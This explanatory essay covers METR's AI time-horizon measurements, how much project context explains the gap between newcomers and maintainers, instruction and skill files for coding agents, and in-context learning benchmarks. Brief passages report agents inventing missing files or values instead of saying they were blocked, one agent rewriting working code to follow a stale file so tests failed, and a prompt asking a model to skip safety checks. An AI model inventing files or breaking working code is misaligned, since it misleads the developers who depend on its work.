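A newcomer can take much longer on a task than a colleague who already knows the project, so "eight hours of human work" is ambiguous unless it specifies how well the person knew the project. METR bases its time horizons on people who have the skills for a task but have usually never seen the project before. An agent's time horizon is therefore shorter than the published figure when measured in an experienced employee's hours. Most of the evidence on how much shorter comes from one small experiment.

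### How METR times people and reads off a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method in full. METR used 170 tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions that take about a second, such as which file is most likely to contain a password, to software projects that take up to 30 hours. It hired contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. Altogether, people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

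A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. When METR had no usable attempts at a task, as with 21 of the original tasks, researchers estimated the time.

Each agent then attempts each task several times. A run counts as a success if it reaches a threshold that METR sets from human performance. The logistic curve that METR fits to these results becomes a straight line when success is written as log odds:

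log(p / (1 − p)) = β·(log h − log t)

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. A factor of five implies a steepness β of about 0.86, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

METR designs its tasks to need little context, to make the comparison fair to both sides. Even so, in 50 recordings METR reviewed, contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. The contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter and partly offsets their lack of context.

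### Contractors, maintainers and agents on the same issues

To see how much context matters, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from the repository that holds METR's own analysis code. An issue is a request to fix or add something, and the repository's maintainers had resolved these five in their ordinary work. One issue described two unrelated jobs, so METR split it to make six tasks in total. METR recorded how long contractors took on four of them and ran agents built on three 2024 models on all six.

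Maintainers graded the results as they would grade a colleague's code. A change scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had small flaws but they could still merge it, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | Ratio | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
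| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | about 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slight variant | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 18.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Issue 11 was the simplest for the maintainers. It required adding short comments to ten Python files, which they did in less than five minutes. A contractor needed over an hour and a half, and the agents never completed it in about 30 runs.

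o1 could do half of all 39-minute tasks, so it should rarely fail a five-minute one. For the four tasks with both times, the fitted curve (β = 0.86) predicts how many each agent should complete, depending on whose time counts as the task's length.

| Agent | 50% horizon | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 2.2 of 4 | 0.5 of 4 | 0.4 |
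| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 min | 3.0 of 4 | 1.1 of 4 | 1.5 |
| o1 | 39 min | 3.2 of 4 | 1.3 of 4 | 1.7 |

The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and much worse than expected from the maintainers' times. The comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit, but it supports METR's view that time horizons better match the work of a low-context worker (a competent person new to the project) than that of a high-context worker (someone who already knows it well).

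However, agents and contractors had different problems. The contractors often didn't know the repository's tools and techniques, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data files). The agents consistently knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. Contractors' times predicted the agents' results in this case, but they might not if agents became much better at navigating a codebase and contractors did not.

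### Converting an eight-hour horizon into maintainer time

METR reports that contractors in the experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing an agent's published horizon by that ratio converts it to maintainer time. An eight-hour horizon corresponds to between 27 and 96 minutes of a maintainer's work, and a 40-hour horizon to between about two and eight hours.

The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 29 if the four tasks are treated as a random sample of all software work. The actual uncertainty is larger, because all four tasks came from one repository that METR's own staff maintained. The ratio of 5.5 for issue 8 is a lower limit, because the contractor had not produced a mergeable change after 113 minutes.

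A bigger problem is that the ratio may change with the length of the task. Three of the four maintainer times were five minutes. A contractor has to install the tools and find the right files before even a trivial fix, and that could take an hour whether the fix itself takes five minutes or five hours. The four timings fit such a pattern quite well:

contractor's time = 70 minutes + 2.1 × maintainer's time

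By this formula, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to about 3.2 hours of a maintainer's work, and a 40-hour horizon to about 18 hours. These may be overestimates, because the formula's slope depends on issue 8, which the contractor hadn't finished. Still, the same four tasks are compatible with estimates for an eight-hour horizon that differ by a factor of seven.

Kwa and colleagues also have some evidence that the gap narrows on longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. METR had contractors do four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes. They typically took 33 minutes, about eight times METR's midpoint for that category. On two tasks rated at one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, only about a tenth above the midpoint. This is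 what one would expect if much of a newcomer's disadvantage were a fixed amount of time spent at the start. But six tasks are again very few, and the informed engineer's times are estimated rather than measured.

METR also tested AI tools directly with high-context workers in a 2025 randomised trial, the study of experienced developers that Patel cited. In it, 16 open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in repositories they knew well, and they took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. The tasks took them about two hours on average, which would be 10 to 36 hours for a contractor who takes 5 to 18 times as long. The best model in Kwa and colleagues' measurements, o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the slowdown is not very surprising, even though the developers were using AI as an assistant and not handing over whole tasks. The size of the effect is weak evidence about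 agents in late 2026, which have horizons about 20 times longer.

### When the task is long enough to learn on

A contractor has no time to benefit from what they learn on a five-minute fix, but they become more productive over a month-long project. The time METR would record for them on the longer project therefore includes both the learning and the faster work that follows.

The ratio of newcomers' completion times to experienced workers' should therefore fall as tasks lengthen, even if newcomers don't lose a fixed amount of time at the start. For the new hire in the earlier calculation, it falls from 3.3 on a very short task to 1.8 on one that takes an experienced colleague a month, and 1.2 on one that takes six months. A conversion factor measured on five-minute fixes would be much too high for projects of this length.

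An agent that matched a newcomer on such a project would also have overcome more of the disadvantage that Patel describes, because it would have either learned what the newcomer learned or managed without it. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work (167 hours) as a milestone partly because new hires begin to finish onboarding and produce value at around that point. An agent with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to acquire context as an employee does, and then also do high-context tasks.

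That conclusion depends on why the task takes a month. If a benchmark task is long only because it requires a lot of code, an agent could complete it without learning much. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. In a note on the method's limitations, one of its main authors at METR asked whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the same feedback from a manager, or could do the job without a manager at all. The question had no right answer, because none of the tasks involved a multi-turn conversation with a person.

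Researchers could find out how much people learn from a long task by giving the contractors another task in the same project afterwards. If they finished it much faster than contractors who were new to the project, they had learned a lot from the original task. An agent that could do the original task but was then no faster or more reliable on the follow-up than an agent new to the project would not have learned from the work in the way people did.

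### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best agents well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. In early March, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

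The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026 includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can now finish week-long tasks. The 3.6-month doubling time is roughly half the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. When a contractor new to a project spends a week on a task, that week includes the time they spend learning. Someone estimating the time might easily imagine a worker who already understands the project, which is probably why the estimates for the easy SWE-bench tasks were too low for newcomers. If the estimates for week-long tasks have the same bias, agents are doing work that would take a newcomer more than a week, and the published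 horizons are too short. If estimators instead allow too much time for learning, the horizons are too long. To find out which, researchers would have to time people on at least some of these tasks.

### How far errors in the human times matter

Two reanalyses in late 2026 examined the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) objected that METR treats each task's time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so an eight-hour horizon could become anything from 3.5 to 18 hours.

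METR also leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. If a contractor gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours for someone like them, but the attempt doesn't affect METR's figure. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. METR had reason to exclude them, because its payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early on a hard task and move on to one that would pay better. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of about an hour and a half for the contractors themselves, even though METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task. They thought this figure was artificially low.

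The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the trend. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, if METR tended to give the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

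In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to replace the straight line relating human time to difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

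One possible reason is that METR's contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That makes a task longer for people without making it much harder for an agent. It is also a problem for any conversion into maintainer time, because dividing a task's length by 12 may change its difficulty for an agent a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the task started on the curve.

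### Work without quick, clear feedback

METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, and few penalized a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have at least nine. Each extra feature lowered agents' success rates by about eight percentage points compared with what a task's length would predict. But agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others.

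The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's employees did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's reporting. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

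A lack of context could explain part of the models' weakness at designing evaluations, since METR's staff know which evaluations they need and which ideas have already failed. It is less likely to explain their weakness on the philosophical arguments, which someone can assess without having worked at METR. Giving an agent a perfect memory of a project would therefore solve the problem of missing context but not that of poor judgement. METR had too few judgement tasks to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

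Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that agents do much worse on everyday work than METR's measurements imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons from this data with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The estimated METR-style horizons were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

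If the companies counted the time an experienced employee would need, METR's 5- to 18-fold ratio would explain a large part of this gap, and a factor of about two to eight would remain. How people judge the work could explain some of the rest. Agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

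## Context, skill and preferences, and what can be handed over in writing

When a maintainer makes a change in five minutes that takes a contractor an hour and a half, the reason may be that the maintainer knows where the relevant code is, has more practice at that kind of change, or knows what the other maintainers will accept. People call all of this experience, but only some of it could be written down for an agent.

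Acquired context consists of facts that someone learns about a particular project or organisation. Acquired skill is ability that improves with practice. A worker also learns what particular people prefer, such as how much detail a certain reviewer likes in a comment. The categories overlap, because a preference becomes a fact about the project once somebody states it.

| | How a person acquires it | Can people write it down? | Might a model have it from training? |
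|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Reading, asking, running into problems | Mostly, if someone keeps the text up to date | Only for public, widely used projects |
| Skill | Practice with feedback | Procedures yes, technique often not | Often, especially in software |
| Preferences | Seeing what people accept and send back | Yes, if they can explain their choices | Common tastes, but not one reviewer's |

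Lambert complains that nobody gives models the context an employee has. Perhaps this context is all that agents lack, and people could write it down for them. Several experiments have tested this by giving agents text that people wrote.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Someone who can ride a bicycle, for example, usually can't explain how they keep their balance. An expert can't hand over this kind of tacit knowledge in a document, even if they want to.

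A model doesn't need instructions for everything, though. Language models learned to write fluent English from examples, without anyone stating all the rules. Tacit knowledge is an obstacle mainly when the training data had no examples of it, such as knowledge of what one podcast's audience likes.

Models may also be able to put some of it into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to infer the knowledge behind experts' decisions and write it out for novices. An agent could try the same with several months of Patel's corrections, but in the first week of a new project it would have few decisions to learn from.

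Practice can also improve someone's work in one place without improving it elsewhere. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, studied more than 38,000 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. About 30% of the state's heart surgeons worked at more than one hospital in a typical quarter. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the study found that patients were less likely to die if their surgeon had done more operations at the same hospital in the previous quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in those operations was associated with a fall in the death rate of 0.34 percentage points, or about 19% of the average predicted rate. A similar increase at other hospitals was associated with a fall of only 0.01 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

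The study measured only what a few more operations added to surgeons' years of training, so it doesn't show that surgeons lose their existing skill when they change hospitals. It also doesn't prove that practice caused the improvement. A surgeon might have worked well with one hospital's staff from the start and taken more patients there, and Huckman and Pisano acknowledge that their data can't separate such a match from learning. A busy surgeon may also be able to demand the best nurses.

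In *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, Chen (2021) used American insurance records to measure how much the doctor performing a heart procedure had previously worked with the doctors looking after the patient. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10–14%.

A hospital could write down where it keeps its equipment and what each anaesthetist prefers. But experienced surgical teams often talk very little while operating, so their members may never have put much of what they know about each other into words. An agent that works alone in a codebase needs less of this knowledge than one that has to fit into a team.

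### Supplying the missing facts

Written facts help an agent a lot when it has no other way to get them. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) invented four software libraries so that no model could have learned about them in training. They then asked models to convert code from each library's old version to its new one. Each conversion had 12 requirements. Without the rules or the source files, the models met none in any of 154 trials. With both in the prompt, they met at least nine in 299 of 300 trials and all 12 in 213.

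When the researchers withheld a fact, agents often guessed a value or made up the missing file. Some models always reported being blocked, while others never did. A person supplying context therefore can't rely on the agent to ask for missing information.

Training can supply the same facts for a well-known library, but this knowledge is unreliable if the library changes. Mohammadi and colleagues also renamed everything in the programming interface of Pydantic, a popular Python library, and had seven models do a conversion from memory. In 66 of 70 trials, the models passed exactly the same 24 of 79 tests, probably because they had all memorised the same names.

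Most real projects differ from both cases because the agent can read the code. Many also have an instruction file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether such files help. They gave four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. Each agent attempted the tasks with and without the developers' own instruction files. The files raised success rates by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and raised costs by up to 19%. Files the agents generated themselves did worse.

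Much of the text was redundant because agents could find the relevant code by searching. Eight of the 12 developers' files included an overview of the codebase, but agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the first relevant piece of code as agents without one.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 53.3% of the time without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment was too small to settle much, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

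The near misses are more informative. Khatri looked at failures in which the agent had passed almost all the tests, and concluded that agents lacked implementation skill rather than facts that a file could have supplied. In one case, an agent built an optimisation but introduced a bug into it. In another, the task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent made the program retry after a failure. The second failure looks as much like ignorance of the maintainers' preference as a lack of skill, because both designs can be reasonable and the maintainers wanted one of them.

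These experiments may underestimate what instruction files contribute. Gloaguen and colleagues gave a model the correct solution to each task and had it rewrite the task description to specify the expected behaviour precisely. Their agents therefore started with more information than a typical request contains. Both experiments also counted a task as a success if the code passed tests, but passing tests doesn't show whether a reviewer would have liked the code.

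Agents do pick up stated preferences from a file. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises another of Mohammadi's experiments, in which agents chose the preferred way of writing the code in 33% of decisions without a written standard and 100% with one. The hopeful case looks right for preferences that people can express as rules.

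Files can also save time without changing the outcome. One repository Khatri used included a written warning that its full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. These figures come from only five tasks, but a similar slow check came up at Asana, where engineers had to discover it for themselves.

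### Skill files that people wrote

A skill file contains instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and worked examples. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skill files on 87 tasks in eight fields, most of which would take a specialist one to four hours. The files could explain how to solve a class of problems but could not contain the answer to the task itself. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 46.8% to 66.5%.

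The improvement from skill files was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which covers software well but some specialised procedures poorly. On one task, detecting intrusions into a computer network, agents never succeeded without the skill files and succeeded 81.5% of the time with them.

Written skills helped much more than written context, even though skill is supposed to be harder to write down. One likely reason is that an agent can learn about a repository by reading it, whereas the right procedure for analysing laboratory data may not be anywhere in the folder. Many of the most useful files also contained results of somebody's practice that are easy to write down, such as scripts with well-chosen default settings and warnings about oddities in a data source. The experiment provides little evidence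 about skills that are hard to put into writing, such as playing the saxophone.

The average also overstates how much a typical skill file would help, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference.

Adding more text often made the files less helpful. Compact skill files raised success rates by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, but comprehensive documentation raised them by only 0.7. Agents with four or more files for a task also gained less than those with one to three. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the files lowered the success rate, for example by prescribing an unnecessarily heavy method when the agent's usual approach would have worked. A general procedure can therefore do harm if it comes without instructions on when to use it.

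Choosing the right file is also harder when there are many. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), the benefit on the same benchmark fell substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which files to load, or find them in a collection of about 34,000. A company that wrote down everything its employees knew would create a similar search problem for its agents. (Skill files that agents wrote for themselves before starting a SkillsBench task made them do worse than having none.)

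### Instructions that have gone out of date

Useful instructions can become wrong as a project changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of the instruction files after adding them. Some of those files may still be accurate, but a separate check flagged 23% of 356 public repositories for references to code that no longer existed.

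Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

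This is probably because the harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that malicious text hidden in a web page or document can't take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu added one sentence telling agents to follow the existing code if it disagreed with the documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

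That sentence would be bad advice in many migrations, where the existing code uses the old convention and the file may describe the new one. Xu and Wu tested only projects whose file was out of date. An engineer two weeks into a migration would know which source to trust on each point. A file can record this too, but someone has to keep updating it.

Outdated instructions don't always stop agents from completing a task. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three instructions that had become outdated in real repositories and ran agents 732 times, with each instruction left unchanged, corrected or deleted. The agents completed nearly all the tasks in every condition. With an outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run than with the correct one. More worryingly, in 19 of 40 runs its first check of its fix ran no tests, yet the harness reported the command as successful.

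No agent corrected the instruction file. An employee misled by the old command might remember the mistake, but an agent in a fresh session would repeat it. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of building software with agents, describes a more harmful case. An outdated specification led an agent to connect new code to a system that the developers had already replaced. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake.

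### What a maintainer knew about ten comments

The contractor had almost all the skills needed for the METR issue about comments in ten files, since any experienced programmer can write a comment. The 2024 models could write comments too.

Context probably mattered more. The maintainer already knew what the ten files did and how they fitted together, while the contractor had to work it out.

Preferences mattered as well. The contractor's version was good enough to merge, but the maintainers saw small flaws in it. Kwa and colleagues found that different maintainers' scores for the same work were 88–91% correlated, compared with 50–60% for contractors' scores. The maintainers may have agreed on what good work looked like, or may all have understood the code well enough to notice the same mistakes.

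The maintainer could have given an agent a list of the ten files, a line about each and a sample comment. That would probably be enough for a current agent, but writing it might take longer than the five-minute fix. Maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes reviewing each submission, so delegating a fix this small would save only about a minute and a half. If a more general note on the codebase took half an hour to write, the agent would have to make 20 such fixes to save that much time. For fixes that take a maintainer 20 minutes, two would be enough, provided that the agent got them right and the note was still accurate.

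## Learning from what is in the context window

An agent can use a maintainer's note, a failed test, a reviewer's comment or a file it opened an hour ago only while that information is in the model's context window. How much the agent can learn from its context depends on what models can pick up from text and how much text they can use at once.

### How earlier text changes later output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to connect one piece of text to another. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through several dozen layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would be useful at this point in the text, the key represents what kind of information the token contains, and the value is the information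 itself.

To process token i, the model compares its query with the key of every token up to that point. It converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and then adds up the values in those proportions:

a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij·v_j

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the dimension of a key, and both sums run over all tokens up to i. The output alters the token's vector, and the next layer repeats the process with the altered vectors. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token.

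After the failed date test in the Python migration, for example, the queries for the next date conversion may match the keys of the tokens that recorded the failure, and the values of those tokens then push the model towards the right format. The keys and values work a bit like temporary weights, since they come from this particular text, change how the model processes everything after it, and disappear with the context.

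A model can pick up a fact, a format or a rule from a single mention, as happened with the software libraries that Mohammadi and colleagues invented. It is less clear how attention could produce skill that grows with practice. The model applies the same weights on its hundredth attempt as on its first, so any improvement has to come from the record of previous attempts in its context window.

### New rules and knowledge in CL-bench

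*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn things that appear only in their context. It is different from Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether agents improve over a series of tasks. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language or the manual for an invented product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

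When given the context, ten leading models from 2025 solved an average of only 17.2% of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%. Tencent, whose researchers helped create the benchmark, reported solid gains in context learning for its Hy3 preview model in April 2026.

These scores look worse than they are, because an answer counts only if it meets all of a task's requirements, and the average task has 16.6. If a model met each requirement independently with probability r, it would solve an average task with probability r^16.6, so a score of 23.7% corresponds to an r of about 92%. If missed requirements cluster in the same answers, r is lower. Either way, a model can follow most of an unfamiliar rulebook and still fail most tasks. That is a serious problem for an agent whose reviewer sends back any change with a mistake, but less so if the agent can run tests and fix what it missed.

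Most failures involved information that was in the context. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored context in 55% of its failed answers and misused it in 62%, with many answers showing both. In one task, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro for an urgent drone delivery and told it to call a nonexistent function to skip the safety checks. The model correctly refused, but its alternative left out the airspace request that the manual required. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to the task or its context, and 71.6% to explicit statements there. The twelve methods it tested for helping models use context gave only limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt.

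Models did about six percentage points worse when they had to work out a rule from data than when the context stated it. This matters for on-the-job learning because reviewers seldom state all their preferences, so a new colleague infers many of them from what gets accepted. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion benchmark closer to that situation, with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, fragmentary notes and activity records.

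### Whether models learn from success and failure

Practice improves skill partly because people repeat what worked and drop what didn't. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh et al., 2026) tested whether models do the same when given a record of earlier attempts and their scores. The tasks were short programming problems and simple science experiments in a text-based simulation. Models did better with the record than without it, but they improved almost as much when the researchers removed the scores or reversed them so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best.

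In a more controlled version, six models saw five fixed attempts at each of 60 programming problems. Seeing the record of attempts helped in 147 of the 360 model-problem combinations, but true scores helped more than both reversed and random scores in only 14. That count probably understates the effect of the scores, because ties counted as no effect and may have been common if many of the problems were easy.

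The researchers also measured how often a model copied attempts it had seen. When one model was not shown the record of attempts, 16% of its programs matched one of them by coincidence. When it saw the attempts without their scores, 34% matched, and matches to the worst attempt increased more than matches to the best. Adding the true scores shifted the model's copying in the right direction, but this effect was only about 14% as large as the effect of showing an attempt at all.

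The experiment used small and mid-sized models and gave them only scores, which don't show what went wrong. An agent usually gets an error message or a reviewer's comment, which it can use as a fact. The experiment is therefore evidence against learning by trial and error from scores alone, but it provides little evidence about how well the best models learn from informative feedback.

### Learning an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3

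The best models now learn short games from experience at least as efficiently as people do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a benchmark of original games with no instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

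People could solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
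| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Smaller models have improved much less. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October and a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model scored 5.81%.

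The two results for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model in different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model decides to keep. The other preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and compacts it when it gets long. At low reasoning effort, the difference was even larger, with scores of 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% with preserved reasoning. Runs with preserved reasoning also used about half as many tokens on games that Astra solved both ways, presumably because the model didn't have to work things out again. So a large part of what Astra learned about a game was in its context but missing from its notes. Part of the rise in the table also comes from the change of harness, since The Decoder reported in July that official scores counted only the model's own performance.

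With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is evidence against the idea that models always need far more experience than people to learn something new. However, the measure counts actions and not thinking, so a model can reason at length before each move. People attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so the benchmark tests what someone learns in roughly ten minutes. The games follow fixed rules and everything relevant appears on the screen, which is rarely true of a three-week project.

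Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's jump, but The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. The ARC Prize Foundation already suspected that developers had trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for instance, used the correct number for each colour without being told the code. But memorised solutions would help little in ARC-AGI-3's private games, because the designers required each game to differ substantially from the others. If practice on similar games produced the gains, it probably did so by making models better at learning new games.

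### Training models to learn in context

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn from earlier attempts at a task. A model got three attempts at the same puzzle, with the earlier ones still in its context, and its reward was the number that succeeded. It could therefore get a higher reward by using the first attempt to gather information. The researchers trained on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. They then froze the weights and tested the model on two games it hadn't trained on: maze navigation and Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden sequence.

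| Success on the third attempt | Before training | Ordinary RL | RL across attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The model trained with ordinary RL played the same games but was rewarded for single attempts. It started out better than the untrained model but then stopped improving or got worse, whereas the model with the new training kept improving from one attempt to the next and, after a failed first attempt at the maze, visited more new squares than either of the others. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-5.2 on the two games.

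This is a small version of the test that could settle the disagreement between Amodei and Patel, and its result favours Amodei. Broad training improved the model's ability to learn, with no change to its weights during the test. The test still differs greatly from office work. Mastermind resembles Wordle, each attempt lasted at most nine moves, and the model's 32,000-token window limited it to three attempts. In a project, the same task also seldom comes up again. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) sets up a more realistic test, in which one model studies past attempts and writes instructions that another must use on new tasks.

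Learning within a run also extends to much longer work. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks that had taken human experts 57 hours on average. The agents could submit work, get feedback and try again. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is time, S_max is the score the agent would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. If β were 1, an agent would reach 75% of its ceiling after three times t_mid and 90% after nine times, so progress slows down much as it does for people.

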